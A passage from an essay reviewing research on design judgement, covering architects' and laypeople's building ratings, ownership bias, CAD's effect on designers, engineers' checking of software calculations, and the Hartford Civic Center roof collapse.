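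The architects correctly expected laypeople to like the buildings more than architects did. They predicted an average rating of 5.37, close to the laypeople's 5.55, while the other architects gave an average of 4.11. But they couldn't tell which buildings laypeople would like. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.16 with the laypeople's ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The predictions mostly reflected the taste of their own profession, with a correlation of 0.74 with the other architects' ratings.

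Disney's headquarters in Burbank, California, designed by Michael Graves, is an extreme example. Architects rated it 2.44 and predicted that laypeople would give it the same rating, but laypeople rated it 7.26. The architects predicted laypeople's ratings better for I. M. Pei's Bank of China Tower in Hong Kong, which they expected laypeople to like, but they liked that building themselves.

Brown and Gifford traced the errors to differences in how architects and laypeople see qualities such as friendliness, originality and meaning. Laypeople strongly preferred the buildings that other laypeople found meaningful. The architects' predictions were unrelated to which buildings laypeople found meaningful, but closely followed which ones architects found meaningful. Gifford and colleagues later scored 59 physical features of 42 large buildings and concluded that architects and laypeople interpret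 the same features differently (abstract on the website Sustasis).

The architects varied widely in how well they predicted laypeople's ratings. The best architect's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual ratings, while nine of the 25 architects had negative correlations. Years of experience made no significant difference to accuracy.

A Czech team ran a version of the study with younger people and got a very different result. In *Differences between young architects' and non-architects' aesthetic evaluation of buildings*, Šafárová, Pírko and colleagues (2019) recruited 54 architecture students and recent graduates and 55 laypeople, all aged 21 to 28. Participants in both groups gave their own ratings of 40 family houses, then guessed how the other group would rate them.

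| Correlation between | Brown and Gifford | Šafárová and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Architects' predictions and laypeople's ratings | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Architects' predictions and architects' ratings | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Architects' ratings and laypeople's ratings | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Laypeople's predictions and architects' ratings | Not tested | 0.96 |

The young architects predicted laypeople's taste fairly well, but would have done even better by submitting their own ratings as predictions. The laypeople, who had no experience of architecture, predicted the architects' ratings almost perfectly.

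Šafárová and colleagues suspect that architects lose touch with public taste later in their careers. The two studies can't establish this, because they used different buildings as well as different architects. The Czech houses came in four easily recognised types, and both groups ranked the types in the same order, with wooden houses first, then modern houses, prefabricated houses from catalogues, and "McMansions" (oversized houses in a mixture of styles) last. Anyone who knew that order could predict a good part of the ratings. This may not have been possible with the large buildings in the Canadian study.

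These results matter for measuring design judgement. Brown and Gifford's architects largely agreed with one another, so a panel of architects, but not one of laypeople, would probably have considered most of them sound judges. An AI developer who trained a reward model on their ratings would get a system that pleased architects.

All 25 architects worked in a profession that generates designs, but they had not learned from it which buildings the public likes. The circus creators may have learned more about their public because performers see an audience's reaction at once, while architects rarely watch strangers look at a façade. Neither study tested that explanation. Participants also didn't have to find faults in either study, so the creators' advantage may not extend to noticing that a beam is too thin.

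### Attachment to one's own ideas

Circus creators overrated their own acts, and people show the same bias in other kinds of creative work. In the experiments in *The Creative Endowment Effect*, pairs of people reviewed the same ideas and earned a reward for submitting only good ones. People submitted more weak ideas when choosing among their own than among another person's. Telling them about the bias did not remove it, but they became more selective when they returned to their ideas several months later.

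Few design projects can wait several months for the designer to become more objective, and bringing in a fresh reviewer is quicker. An architect who delegates to an AI system starts out as a fresh reviewer, but may become attached to a layout after writing the prompt for it and picking it out of fifty. These experiments did not examine whether that happens.

Studies of engineering design have less consistent results. In *The Effects of Gender and Idea Goodness on Ownership Bias*, Toh, Strohmetz and Miller gave 110 first-year engineering students 20 minutes to sketch ideas for a product, such as a device for frothing milk. Two days later, the students sorted anonymous sketches, both their own and their teammates', into ideas worth considering and ideas to drop. Across 2,517 decisions, the students showed no overall preference for their own work. Men accepted slightly more of their own ideas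 than of their teammates' (62.8 per cent against 59.6 per cent), while women accepted fewer of their own (55.9 per cent against 64.3 per cent).

Toh and colleagues also found that the students were too kind to their own weak ideas and too hard on their own good ones:

| Share of ideas that students accepted | Their own | Their teammates' |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ideas | 53.7% | 44.3% |
| Good ideas | 76.7% | 98.1% |

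Toh and colleagues' definition of a good idea could produce this pattern without any bias. They counted an idea as good if most of the creator's teammates accepted it with enough confidence, and left out the creator's own verdict. Suppose that students in teams of four toss coins instead of judging, accepting an idea on heads, and that an idea counts as good when at least two of the creator's three teammates accept it. The teammates would accept 75 per cent of the good ideas and 25 per cent of the weak ones, because their own tosses decided which were which. The creators would accept half of each, so compared with their teammates they would seem to favour their own weak ideas and neglect their good ones.

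*Is Ownership Bias Bad?* reports a similar result for 45 design professionals at two engineering companies, who favoured their own ideas only when the ideas had little future value. The design team also rated the ideas' value, so the same doubt may apply. Expert raters also scored the ideas for creativity, and the professionals favoured those of their own ideas that were useful and elegant but not very creative.

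The bias can continue long after the first sketches. Zheng and Miller cite research which found that managers who had started a project were less likely to realise it was failing, and more likely to keep funding it, than managers who took charge later.

Being good at generating ideas does not seem to make people good at choosing them, either. Miller and Toh found that the students who came up with the most novel ideas tended to choose conservative ones to develop, according to Penn State, where they did the research. Miller adds that the ability to generate really good ideas does not correlate with preferring them when selecting.

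This is compatible with Berg's experiment, which compared people who had just generated ideas with people who had just listed criteria, not talented generators with ordinary ones. Generating ideas first could help a moderately inventive person judge better, even if the most inventive person in the office is a poor judge. An office's most inventive designers therefore may not be its best reviewers of AI-generated work.

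### Choosing which early idea to develop

Designers have to decide which of their ideas to pursue while all of them are still rough. In *When silver is gold*, Berg (2019) tested how well people do this in five experiments, which Dylan Walsh (2019) describes for Stanford's business school. Participants worked on projects such as inventing a piece of fitness equipment or a way to keep people awake in self-driving cars. They typically came up with three ideas, ranked them from most to least promising, and developed one. Separate groups of experts and consumers then rated the finished ideas for creativity.

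Participants' rankings were correct when they spent only a little time developing the ideas, but when they spent longer, the ideas they had ranked second tended to end up the most creative. Independent raters judged these second-ranked ideas to be more abstract than the favourites. An abstract idea may need more development than a concrete one before anyone can see its merits. Participants were better at identifying their best idea when Berg had them ask why an idea was good instead of how it was good.

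When someone has ten or twenty ideas to choose from, Berg expects the best one to be somewhere in the top half of their ranking, below their favourite but not necessarily second. That would be a problem for an architect who has fifty layouts and time to develop only one.

Everyone in these experiments ranked their own ideas, so the results do not show whether an outsider would have chosen better. An outsider might undervalue a vague idea for the same reason its creator did. Designers might learn to allow for vagueness by watching enough rough ideas develop, and people who see only finished proposals would not get that experience. But each of Berg's experiments covered a single project, so they cannot show whether people improve with practice.

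### Learning to judge by judging

Generating ideas can distort judgement, so learners may benefit more from practising judgement directly. A student could spend a week comparing a hundred houses instead of designing one. They would see far more variety and have no design of their own to defend.

Some design teachers have built exercises on this idea. *Learning by Evaluating* (Thorne, Mentzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which students compare pairs of designs by other students and choose the better one in each pair. The method borrows from comparative judgement, a way of assessing work that is hard to mark on a scale. Assessors make many such choices, which together produce a ranking.

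In *Learning by evaluating (LbE) through adaptive comparative judgment*, Bartholomew, Mentzer and colleagues (2020) studied the method with 550 undergraduates. Students who did the comparisons performed better on the assignment than their peers, although they were not necessarily good at it. Judging other people's work evidently taught them something they could use in their own.

The study doesn't directly test whether an architect who oversees an AI system can learn to judge designs well without producing any, because it scored the work that students produced. The students also completed the assignment themselves, so they weren't learning from comparisons alone. A direct test would have one group of beginners compare designs while another group spent the same time generating them. Both groups would then judge new designs, and researchers would score their judgments against test results or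 another outside criterion.

The Czech laypeople give some support to the idea that people can learn to judge designs just by looking at them. They knew almost exactly which houses young architects would prefer, presumably from seeing houses and hearing what people say about them. Knowing what architects like is much easier than knowing whether a house will work, but it is still a kind of design judgement, and they acquired it without designing anything.

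Berg's circus managers are evidence against the view that people who generate ideas judge better. They evaluated acts as part of their job and most had also been creators, but they were no better than the public at predicting how well acts would do. The Association for Psychological Science quotes Berg's conclusion that as people gain knowledge of their field, they will probably get worse at forecasting the success of new ideas, or at best stay the same.

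Poor feedback may explain part of the managers' failure. Managers see how audiences respond to the acts they choose, but seldom learn how audiences would have responded to the acts they reject. A manager could therefore reject future hits for years without realizing it. Creators probably get more varied feedback, because they try things that don't work and find out why.

Circus managers are thus a poor guide to how well people could learn from judging under better conditions. A more informative case would be a critic or competition juror who has never designed a building but goes back to see how both the buildings they praised and those they condemned turned out. Architects who review AI-generated plans will usually be in the same position as the managers, because they can visit only the house that somebody builds. For some faults, though, they could also check the plans they rejected. An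 architect worried about overheating could simulate all fifty layouts and find out whether any of the 49 rejected ones would have been cooler.

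## What did CAD change in how designers think and judge?

Designers have handed part of their work to computers before. CAD became practical for architects in the late 1970s, according to *CAD and creativity* (Lawson, 2002), and it gradually replaced the drawing board. With a board, someone has to rule every line, letter every label and redraw the sheet when a wall moves. CAD software does much of this drafting. It also lets designers build a three-dimensional model, rotate it on screen and link its parts so that widening a door moves the wall beside it. Ordinary CAD software doesn't generate design ideas, though.

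Designers who moved to CAD still generated their own designs, but on a screen instead of on paper. If their judgement got worse, the medium must matter, and AI tools might do harm in the same way. Working on a screen might have led Petra, the architecture student, to notice more in her classrooms than she did on paper, or to notice less.

### Early warnings

Mike Cooley began writing about CAD for the AUEW, a British engineering union, in 1972. In *Human Centred Systems* (1987), he warns that employers were starting to treat designers as they had treated factory workers, by splitting skilled jobs into routine steps and letting machines set the pace. Supporters of CAD hoped that computers would do the uncreative part of designing and leave the creative part to people. Cooley objects that designers constantly move between the two. They review the figures, make a judgement and go back to the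 figures, and nobody can predict when they will next need to make a judgement.

Cooley reports that the union found cases in mechanical engineering where CAD increased the rate at which designers had to make decisions by about 1,900 per cent, or twentyfold. He also reports that an engineer's "design efficiency" at a screen falls by 30 to 40 per cent in the first hour and by 70 to 80 per cent in the second.

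Neither number is well supported. Cooley doesn't explain how the union counted decisions. For the fall in efficiency, Cooley cites a paper by A. Bernholz from a 1973 conference in Eindhoven, without saying how many engineers took part, what they designed or how their efficiency was measured. It is also unclear whether the second hour's loss is measured from the start of the session, which would leave the engineer with 20 to 30 per cent of the original efficiency, or from the end of the first hour, which would leave only 12 to 21 per cent.

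The numbers also measure efficiency, not creativity or judgement. Even if Bernholz measured the fall in efficiency perfectly, an engineer who is worn out after two hours at a 1973 screen and recovers by the next morning hasn't lost a skill.

Cooley's evidence of deskilling comes from a more restrictive kind of software. HARNESS, a system for designing buildings, let architects arrange ready-made architectural elements along a route through the building, but they could not use any others. Cooley compares this to playing with Lego. At a British Computer Society meeting, architects from a local authority said that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years found it very hard to get ordinary design work, because employers thought the software had deskilled them. This is a second-hand report of what employers believed, and Cooley mentions no test of whether they were right.

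Cooley didn't think computers had to have this effect. The control engineer Rosenbrock had built a CAD system with displays that helped designers assess a control system's stability and speed of response, and see how to improve it. He contrasted this with breaking design into a sequence of simple choices, which people with less training could make.

Other early researchers studied how CAD changed firms. *The Coming of CAD and the Changing Culture of the Architect's Practice* notes that Cooley predicted in 1977 that CAD might fragment jobs. By 1985, Schaffitzel and Kersten had evidence that firms were reorganising as the flow of design information and the amount of drafting changed. This partly supports Cooley's prediction, but people in a reorganised firm may still judge designs just as well as before.

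### Students at MIT

Donald Schön, who wrote the account of Petra's review, also studied students designing with computers. MIT launched Project Athena in 1983 to bring computers into undergraduate teaching. Schön and the sociologist Sherry Turkle led a study of its effects in four departments between April 1986 and autumn 1987. For the architecture and planning chapter of Turkle and Schön's *Project Athena at MIT* (1988), the team interviewed teachers and students, usually for one to three hours each, and observed courses that used computers.

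Teachers saw benefits in CAD. Frank Miller, who taught architecture, said students became more willing to risk the progress they had made to get further. Gary Hack, who taught site planning, found it easier to criticise students' work and ask for alternatives, because the students were less attached to their first solution. One of his students found a group of houses in a magazine, copied it many times on the computer, and combined the copies into larger and larger clusters. The resulting layout surprised Hack, who had seen most kinds of street layout before.

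Hack also thought that students could become too detached from their designs and from the site. He described a student who had drawn a road on a slope so steep that building the road would require moving a great deal of earth. When Hack asked about it, the student replied that it was "only one contour" (a map line joining points of equal height). But each contour on the screen represented a rise of 25 feet. The student hadn't added more because the lines would have been too close together to tell apart.

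The site for Petra's school could have looked almost flat on a drawing like this. The ground fell by at most 15 feet across the classrooms, so the drawing might not have shown a single contour line there. Quist would then have had little reason to think of the five-foot steps that created the children's nooks.

Hack believed that drawing the contours with a pencil fixes a site in the designer's mind. The student's mistake fits that belief, but a coarse paper map could have caused it too, and later systems could show far more detail. Hack spotted the problem because he knew the site very well, which is different from knowing how to draw it.

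Turkle and Schön acknowledge that opinions can't replace direct observation, but they give them some weight because even people who strongly favoured computers described drawbacks. Still, interviews can't establish whether students who designed on a screen became worse at judging designs than students who used paper.

### A rocket team and a survey

Robertson and Radcliffe (2009), in *Impact of CAD tools on creative problem solving in engineering design*, looked more closely at designers' daily work. They began with a team of six engineers developing an experimental rocket engine. One of the researchers worked on the team, first part-time for 12 months and later full-time for eight, and took notes. Three of the engineers used advanced 3D CAD software. The others used a simpler 2D package and spent much less of their time on it.

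From these notes, Robertson and Radcliffe identified four ways CAD affected how the team solved problems. They call the first enhanced visualisation and communication. CAD greatly helped the engineers picture their ideas and explain them to one another, although crowding around a monitor was a poor way to hold a discussion.

Circumscribed thinking means the software influences which designs people consider. When time was short, the engineers sometimes chose the shape that was easiest to model over the one that best met the requirements. As they became more skilled with the software, some made parts more elaborate than necessary.

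Premature fixation is a form of design fixation that sets in as a CAD model becomes more detailed. One team resisted changes that required reworking the model, even changes that would have solved many problems or made the project less risky.

Finally, bounded ideation is a drop in people's motivation to come up with ideas, caused by long hours of tedious drafting and by software faults. The engineers who didn't use the 3D software produced more ideas, and the best discussions took place away from computers, in small meetings with a lot of sketching. But each group had only three people, and Robertson and Radcliffe did not measure anyone's creativity, so the engineers who used 2D software may have been more inventive to begin with.

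To find out whether other engineers had similar experiences, they surveyed regular users of 3D CAD online. They received 255 responses and analysed the 212 complete ones, which came from 31 countries. Most respondents were experienced. Many had found the survey through online CAD forums, where about one in ten people who saw the invitation took part. People who answer surveys on such forums probably like CAD more than most engineers do.

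Respondents used CAD less, and sketched and talked more, when working on undeveloped ideas than on mature designs. But CAD was still the most common way of working on undeveloped ideas. One respondent feared that modelling so early had "deadened my ability to be a spontaneous thinker". This respondent was describing deskilling in having ideas, not in judging them.

When Robertson and Radcliffe asked how CAD affected the details of people's designs, 19 per cent said that limits in the software, or in their own ability to use it, affected the result, though most of them reported only a mild effect. Just over half said they often went beyond the requirements and aimed for "perfection". About a quarter said their designs would have been the same with any tool. On a separate question, 17 per cent gave answers that suggested periods of low motivation.

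To test for fixation, the survey asked people to imagine they had spent weeks on a detailed model of a hatch that closes automatically to stop high-pressure gas escaping. Their hatch is driven by an electric motor, and a colleague suggests using a pneumatic cylinder. The new design would be simpler and have fewer ways to fail, but much of their work would be wasted. Only 5 per cent chose the answer in which they argued against the change.

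This low figure is only weakly reassuring, because the question presents the new design as clearly better and anyone who wants to keep the old one has to agree that "change for the sake of change is pointless". Few engineers would think that answer describes them. Some respondents wrote in that their decision would depend on the schedule, and the rocket team was under severe time pressure. An engineer who chooses the new design in a survey may still defend the old model when a deadline is three weeks away.

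Robertson and Radcliffe also compared the 124 people who used CAD constantly with the 87 who didn't:

| Share of respondents who | Constant users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Often went beyond the requirements | 59% | 41% |
| Let only the requirements determine the design | 21% | 31% |
| Showed no sign of low motivation | 36% | 26% |
| Showed signs of moderately low motivation | 8% | 20% |
| Would build a highly structured model at once | 16% | 9% |
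| Chose the fixation answer | 7% | 1% |

Constant users were more likely to choose the fixation answer, but the difference comes from about nine people in one group and one in the other. Constant users also reported fewer problems with motivation, the opposite of what Robertson and Radcliffe had expected. Constant use may improve motivation, or people who enjoy CAD may look for jobs that involve a lot of it. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

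Robertson and Radcliffe's conclusions are more worrying than their survey results. They describe premature fixation as quite widespread, but 5 per cent of respondents chose the fixation answer. They describe bounded ideation as relatively infrequent, but 17 per cent gave answers that suggested low motivation.

### When a design looks finished

Robertson and Radcliffe mostly describe how people develop designs, but one observation from the rocket team is about how people judge them. A detailed CAD model on display could convey "an illusion of completeness", which tended to discourage creative thought in the group. Robertson and Radcliffe's survey did not ask about this effect.

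A detailed drawing used to be a reasonable sign that a design was well developed, because adding detail by hand took a long time. An architect working in pencil would usually decide where the windows went before drawing their frames. CAD users can add the frames at any stage, so a fully detailed model may be based on an idea that nobody has questioned.

Turkle's *Simulation and Its Discontents* (2009), based partly on interviews and workshops with designers, describes how architects' designs could look finished before they were. Marshall Tomlin, a young designer who produced his firm's renderings, added details to what looked like final drawings while the engineers were still working out the building's basic geometry. Howard Ramsen, an architect in his fifties, recalled that at a large firm a building would seem finished when the team had put in little more than its first idea. Turkle concludes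 that designers often keep their first idea, even though CAD makes it easy to try others.

The MIT teachers had noticed the opposite in the 1980s, when students using computers gave up their ideas more readily. Turkle and Schön report that the students' computer work tended to be unattractive, and that some teachers encouraged them to improve its appearance with pencils. This may explain the difference, since people may find it easier to abandon a design that looks crude than one that looks ready to build, even when both took little work.

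Ramsen also stopped checking dimensions. When he drew a building himself, he checked every one, but he felt it would be "presumptuous" to check a computer that worked to hundredths of an inch. On one large project he entered something incorrectly, and nobody noticed until the contractor had poured the foundation and begun framing. The contractor, who had always checked manual drawings, admitted to not checking these.

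The precision of the drawings made both men trust the figures. They could presumably still check a dimension, so this was not deskilling.

Reviewers may also notice less if they haven't worked on the model themselves. Donna Gordon, an architect who built computer models for senior colleagues, told Turkle that the people building a model were better at seeing when "something is wrong or something could be better" than the senior architect looking over their shoulder. Gordon had an interest in saying so, and Turkle didn't test the claim. If she is right, an architect who oversees an AI system is worse off than those senior architects. They could rely on Gordon to point out problems, but nobody has worked through an AI-generated design in the same way.

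As an examiner at half a dozen universities in three countries, Lawson found students who combined impressive computer presentations with poor design. He thinks this seldom happened before CAD, because drawing well and designing well require a similar visual sensitivity, so students who could do one could usually do the other. The quality of a drawing was therefore a rough guide to the quality of the building. Examiners who kept relying on that guide after CAD would make more mistakes, even if their own judgement had not declined.

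According to Lawson, experienced juries made such mistakes too. He writes that a number of critics agreed that some designs that won national prizes would have stood no chance before CAD. But this is one group of experts disagreeing with another, with no outside criterion for deciding which group was right.

Drawing by hand could also hide a designer's ability. Lawson describes a student who produced competent but dull work and failed to get onto a second degree course. The student then spent a year at a firm that used a CAD system developed by Lawson's research group, reapplied with excellent work, and later won a final-year prize. He had a good three-dimensional imagination but drew badly, and had been designing only what he could draw. His examiners had judged his earlier designs fairly, but those designs were a poor measure of his ability.

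In an experiment by Robert Aish that Lawson describes, nursery school teachers used a simple CAD system to design a nursery. A panel of other nursery school teachers preferred these designs to ones by architects. The result shows that people who can't draw may have useful design ideas that they couldn't express without CAD. It doesn't prove that the teachers were better designers, since a panel of architects might have chosen differently.

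Lawson calls his evidence largely anecdotal, and the accounts of the illusion of completeness by Robertson and Radcliffe and by Turkle are also observations and interviews. Their agreement makes the illusion plausible, but none of them measured how much it affects people's verdicts. Researchers could measure this by putting the same fault into a rough sketch and a finished-looking model of the same design, showing each to a different group of reviewers, and counting how many in each group notice the fault.

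### Paper against screen

In 2003, Zafer Bilda, who later ran the blindfold study, and Halime Demirkan compared how six designers worked on paper and in digital media. Paper helped the designers more in understanding the problem and coming up with alternative solutions, particularly early in a project. A better understanding of the problem should also help them judge solutions. But six designers are too few to show how general this is, and designers trained with a pencil may do better on paper because they have had more practice with it.

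*An empirical study of cognitive load and constraint-driven innovation* (Tufail, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 master's students in product design, each with two to five years' experience. Eight worked with pencils, paper and simple physical models. The other eight had CAD, digital sketching software, the internet and generative AI. The students had 90 minutes of design time and thought aloud as they worked on two products, a lamp that opens like a flower and a gift box that opens automatically.

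Afterwards, the students rated how much mental effort the work had taken. Tufail and colleagues distinguished the difficulty of the task from the extra effort caused by distractions and awkward tools. The digital group reported more extra effort, averaging 4.5 against 3.0 on a scale of 0 to 10. One student made 43 different searches in 44 minutes. But the digital group found the gift box easier, perhaps because they could look up mechanisms online and test the opening in CAD. They had no such advantage with the lamp.

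The paper group's designs were more original and better accounted for practical limits. Tufail and colleagues found that 63 per cent of the paper group produced new concepts, compared with 25 per cent of the digital group. The paper group also considered the environment five times as often, for example by choosing different materials or adding solar power. In the digital group, one student admitted to searching Google and copying the answers, and another nearly reproduced an existing IKEA lamp.

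These results are weak evidence about CAD. The paper group already specialised in manual drawing and physical models, and the digital group in digital tools, so the students' backgrounds could explain the differences. The digital group could also copy ideas from the internet or ask an AI system for them, and neither is part of drawing on a screen. In a fair test of CAD, both groups would have the same access to other people's ideas.

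The numbers are also less reliable than they appear. Each group had eight students, so 63 and 25 per cent are five students and two students. If the medium made no difference, randomly dividing these 16 students into two groups would still produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. The statistical tests of mental effort treat the ratings as 168 independent observations, although they came from 16 people, so the tests overstate how certain the differences are.

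Tufail and colleagues did not ask students to judge anyone else's designs. Copying an answer without checking it suggests poor judgement, but a student with good judgement might also do it if given only 90 minutes to design two products.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Hardly anyone tested whether designers could still judge designs well after they adopted CAD, even though people sometimes respond to worries about new design tools by pointing out that designers survived it. Researchers mostly asked designers about their habits and feelings, or watched them work. Hanna's *Design reasoning, symbol processing and dematerialised complexity* describes an experiment in which people designed with CAD, but even there attitudes were a main measure, alongside an analysis of the finished designs. The evidence gives good reason to think that CAD changed how many options people explored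 and when they committed to one, but it does not establish whether they became better or worse at telling a good design from a bad one.

Lawson's account of the architect and engineer Santiago Calatrava suggests how researchers could have tested this. Calatrava paints many of his original designs freehand, roughly to scale. When his staff later calculate how large the parts need to be, the results are often very close to the sizes he painted. Researchers could have asked engineers trained before and after the arrival of CAD to estimate the size of the same beams, then compared their estimates with calculations. If the younger engineers had done worse, CAD might have been the reason, although their training would have differed in other ways too.

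Even if CAD left designers' judgement completely intact, delegating design to AI could still damage it, because CAD users still had to supply the idea. An engineer modelling a hatch in CAD has to choose a mechanism, try to fit it into the space and start again when it hits the frame. The engineer can still learn from failures, run into constraints and work out what the hatch needs to do. If an AI system proposes the hatch, the engineer can skip all of this.

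Some of CAD's effects may carry over to AI tools, though not all with the same strength. The illusion of completeness could be stronger, since an architect can get a realistic picture of a house before anyone has decided where the stairs go. The kind of fixation seen in the rocket team could be weaker, because it came from weeks of work on a model, while an AI tool can generate a layout in a minute. AI-generated images may cause fixation in other ways, which a later section covers.

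The architects who used HARNESS came closer to delegating than ordinary CAD users did. The software supplied the parts of the building, and the architects chose how to arrange them. They still had more to work out than someone who picks one of fifty complete layouts. After two or three years, employers doubted that these architects could do ordinary design work. No one compared their reviews of other architects' buildings with reviews by colleagues who had never used the system, which might have shown whether they had also become worse at judging.

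## What happened to engineers' checking when software took over the calculations?

CAD mostly took over drafting. Analysis software took over working out whether a structure will stand up, which is closer to judgement. Structural engineers used to work this out with pencil, paper and a slide rule. *The engineer of the future is a centaur* describes how, over about 50 years, calculators replaced slide rules and engineers became able to run finite-element analysis on any structure. Finite-element software divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the forces in each.

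Engineers still designed the structures themselves, but they increasingly had to check figures they had not calculated. An architect who approves an AI tool's layout is in a similar position. Engineers also have a clear outside criterion, because a roof that is too weak may collapse.

### Checking a beam

To check a computer result, an engineer estimates the answer by a simpler method and compares the two. Suppose a beam 8 m long rests on a support at each end and carries 10 kN on every metre, which is about a tonne per metre. The engineer wants to know the maximum bending moment, a measure of how strongly the load bends the beam. For a beam like this, it occurs in the middle and depends on the load per metre (w) and the length (L):

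wL²/8 = 10 × 8² ÷ 8 = 80 kN·m

A printout of 8 kN·m must therefore be wrong. Perhaps somebody typed in a load of 1 instead of 10.

An engineer who has forgotten the formula can work it out again. The whole load is 80 kN, so each support pushes up with 40 kN. The engineer then imagines cutting the beam in the middle. The left support is 4 m from the cut and produces a moment of 40 × 4 = 160 kN·m. The load on the left half is also 40 kN, but its centre is only 2 m from the cut, so it takes away 80 kN·m and leaves a moment of 80 kN·m.

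The engineer has to know how the real beam behaves before comparing anything. If walls hold both ends rigidly, the moment in the middle drops to about 27 kN·m, and a printout of 27 could be correct. Each end still carries 40 kN because the load and supports are symmetrical.

The check can't catch a mistake that the engineer shares with the software. If everyone has forgotten a water tank that doubles the load, both methods will give 80 when the true answer is 160.

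### Does calculating by hand build judgement?

Engineers have argued for decades about where this sense of the right answer comes from. In *Structural Design and Thinking in Approximations*, Silman (2018), who trained in the 1950s, partly credits the slide rule. A slide rule shows the digits of an answer but not the decimal point, so 8, 80 and 800 look the same, and engineers had to estimate the answer before they started. Silman says this training is why he spots errors in young colleagues' drawings so quickly that they ask how he did it.

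Huston (2007), in *Are We Relying Too Much on Computers?*, adds that engineers used to guess the size of each part of a structure, then spend hours, days or even weeks finding out whether the guess would work. A bad guess meant starting again, so they learned to guess well. Software gives a new answer almost instantly, so a bad guess now wastes almost no time.

Thomas (2009) similarly argues in *If You Want it Done Right, Do it Yourself* that engineers who do enough calculations learn almost by instinct what a particular steel beam can carry. This helps when a contractor on site asks whether a different size would work. Thomas also warns that a program may not check a beam for twisting unless the user finds the option in a menu.

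Brenner (1990) makes an early version of the opposing case in *Ethical Engineering Practice & Creativity*, an article for the journal of the Boston Society of Civil Engineers. He describes how firms used to train graduates by giving them weeks of tedious calculations. Senior engineers expected them to pick up experience by a sort of "osmosis". Personal computers cut a week of this work to a few hours.

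Brenner didn't want the old system back. In the time it takes to solve one complicated frame by hand, a junior could run ten on a computer, changing the assumptions each time to see how the structure responds. A senior engineer would then go through the results with the junior. Firms would have to charge clients for this time, as they had for the calculations, or juniors wouldn't get the chance to learn.

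Under Brenner's plan, juniors stop doing the arithmetic but still learn by trial and error, so the plan doesn't support the claim that people can learn judgement by approving finished designs. It also doesn't replace the penalty for bad guesses, which Huston values, although a senior engineer could ask juniors to write down an estimate before each run.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Silman wants students to spend the first four weeks of a course without calculators, sketching how structures bend and estimating the critical values to within 15 per cent, but he doesn't propose a return to pages of calculations either. Solomon (2010), a young engineer replying to the critics in *Are Young Engineers Unprepared?*, accepts that hand calculation is important. But Solomon thinks engineers also develop judgement by walking around construction sites, listening to contractors and older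 colleagues, and seeing how problems get solved on one project after another.

Solomon also doubts that earlier engineers did all their own calculations. For much of the twentieth century, technicians who were not engineers could find the forces in a truss by drawing lines to scale. In theory, a supervising engineer checked the results.

An article in STRUCTURE magazine applies the argument to AI. It accepts that new engineers won't design with slide rules, but recommends teaching them some simple hand calculations and rules of thumb so they can check what the technology produces.

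Most of these writers rely on experience and anecdotes. Huston comes closest to providing measurements, which he takes from professional examinations he had graded. One question showed candidates the computer output for a two-storey frame and asked whether anything was wrong with it. Fewer than 5 per cent of more than 400 attempted solutions were correct, though the graders knew of seven ways to solve the problem. Another question asked candidates to calculate how far a 30-foot timber beam would sag. Their answers ranged from 72 inches to far less than the width of an atom, and the candidates who gave these two answers didn't question them.

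These results are alarming, given that the candidates had at least four years of practice, but the 5 per cent figure may leave out some who sensed a problem and couldn't prove it. Guessing would get a yes-or-no question right half the time, so the graders must also have required a sound demonstration. The results suggest that many candidates had never learned to check a computer's output. Huston gives no scores for engineers who trained by hand, so the results don't show that the previous generation would have done better.

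### Rules of thumb at work

Researchers have mostly observed engineers using their judgement rather than tested it. *Structural Engineering Heuristics in an Engineering Workplace and Academic Environments* (Barner, Brown and Linton, 2020) describes an earlier study in which Gainsburg, Rodriguez-Lluesma and Bailey observed 19 structural engineers in three workplaces. The engineers used rules of thumb and rough estimates to move early designs forward. They had learned most of these at work, not at university.

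For their study, Barner spent three months as a part-time intern at a firm in Oregon, then took four undergraduate courses. In the first week at the firm, Barner needed the weight of an existing roof. An engineer said to assume 15 pounds per square foot, the firm's usual figure. When Barner used the number again a week later, the same engineer asked where it came from. The engineer then printed a list of material weights and added up the roofing, boards, insulation and ceiling, which came to 9.6 pounds. That left about 5 pounds for the framing and equipment.

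This took a few minutes and taught Barner both the rule and the reason for it, which fits the view that people can teach judgement directly. The reason matters because anyone who knows what the 15 pounds includes can see that the figure won't suit a roof covered in heavy tiles.

Engineers can also keep following a rule after they are no longer sure where it came from. The firm required extra framing if a heavy load hung more than 6 inches from a joint in a roof truss. When a manufacturer's limit turned out to be 3 inches, a senior engineer wasn't certain where the 6-inch limit had come from, and the firm adopted the stricter 3-inch limit.

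The students learned more general methods, including a way to estimate the forces that wind causes in a building frame. Their instructor recommended this estimate for checking software. But Barner and colleagues did not measure whether engineers or students who knew more rules caught more errors.

In *Technology Choices*, Bailey and Leonardi (2015) analyse how features of an occupation, such as engineering, shape the technology its members choose. A related paper, *Minding the Gaps*, calls the space between two technologies in a workflow a "technology gap". For example, an engineer might read forces from one program and type them into another. This is slow and can introduce mistakes, but it gives the engineer a chance to notice that a value is 8 when it should be 80. Linking the programs would avoid the retyping but also remove this chance to catch a mistake.

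### The Hartford roof

Early on 18 January 1978, during a snowstorm, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut fell 25 metres to the arena floor. About 5,000 basketball fans had left a few hours earlier. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars. Its engineers had relied on a computer analysis to show that the unusual, money-saving design was safe.

*Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) draws on the report by Lev Zetlin Associates, which investigated the collapse for the city. The main problem was bracing. A long, thin bar under compression can buckle, bowing sideways and giving way. A brace at its midpoint helps prevent this. In theory, doubling the unbraced length of a slender bar cuts the load it can carry to a quarter.

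The design called for braces every 4.57 m along the bars at the roof's outer edges, but those bars had them only every 9.14 m. The engineers could not see the problem in their computer model because it included only the main bars. They had left out the smaller bars meant to act as braces and the loads that fell between the main joints. Lev Zetlin Associates concluded that a fuller model would have exposed the instability. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2020) also blames the simplified model. The investigators found that the loads on some outer bars exceeded their capacity by 852 per cent.

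Other engineers explained the collapse differently. Loomis, Loomis and colleagues thought the bars had probably failed by twisting. A consultant for the architect's insurers blamed a faulty weld at the scoreboard, and the roof's designers disputed the Zetlin report.

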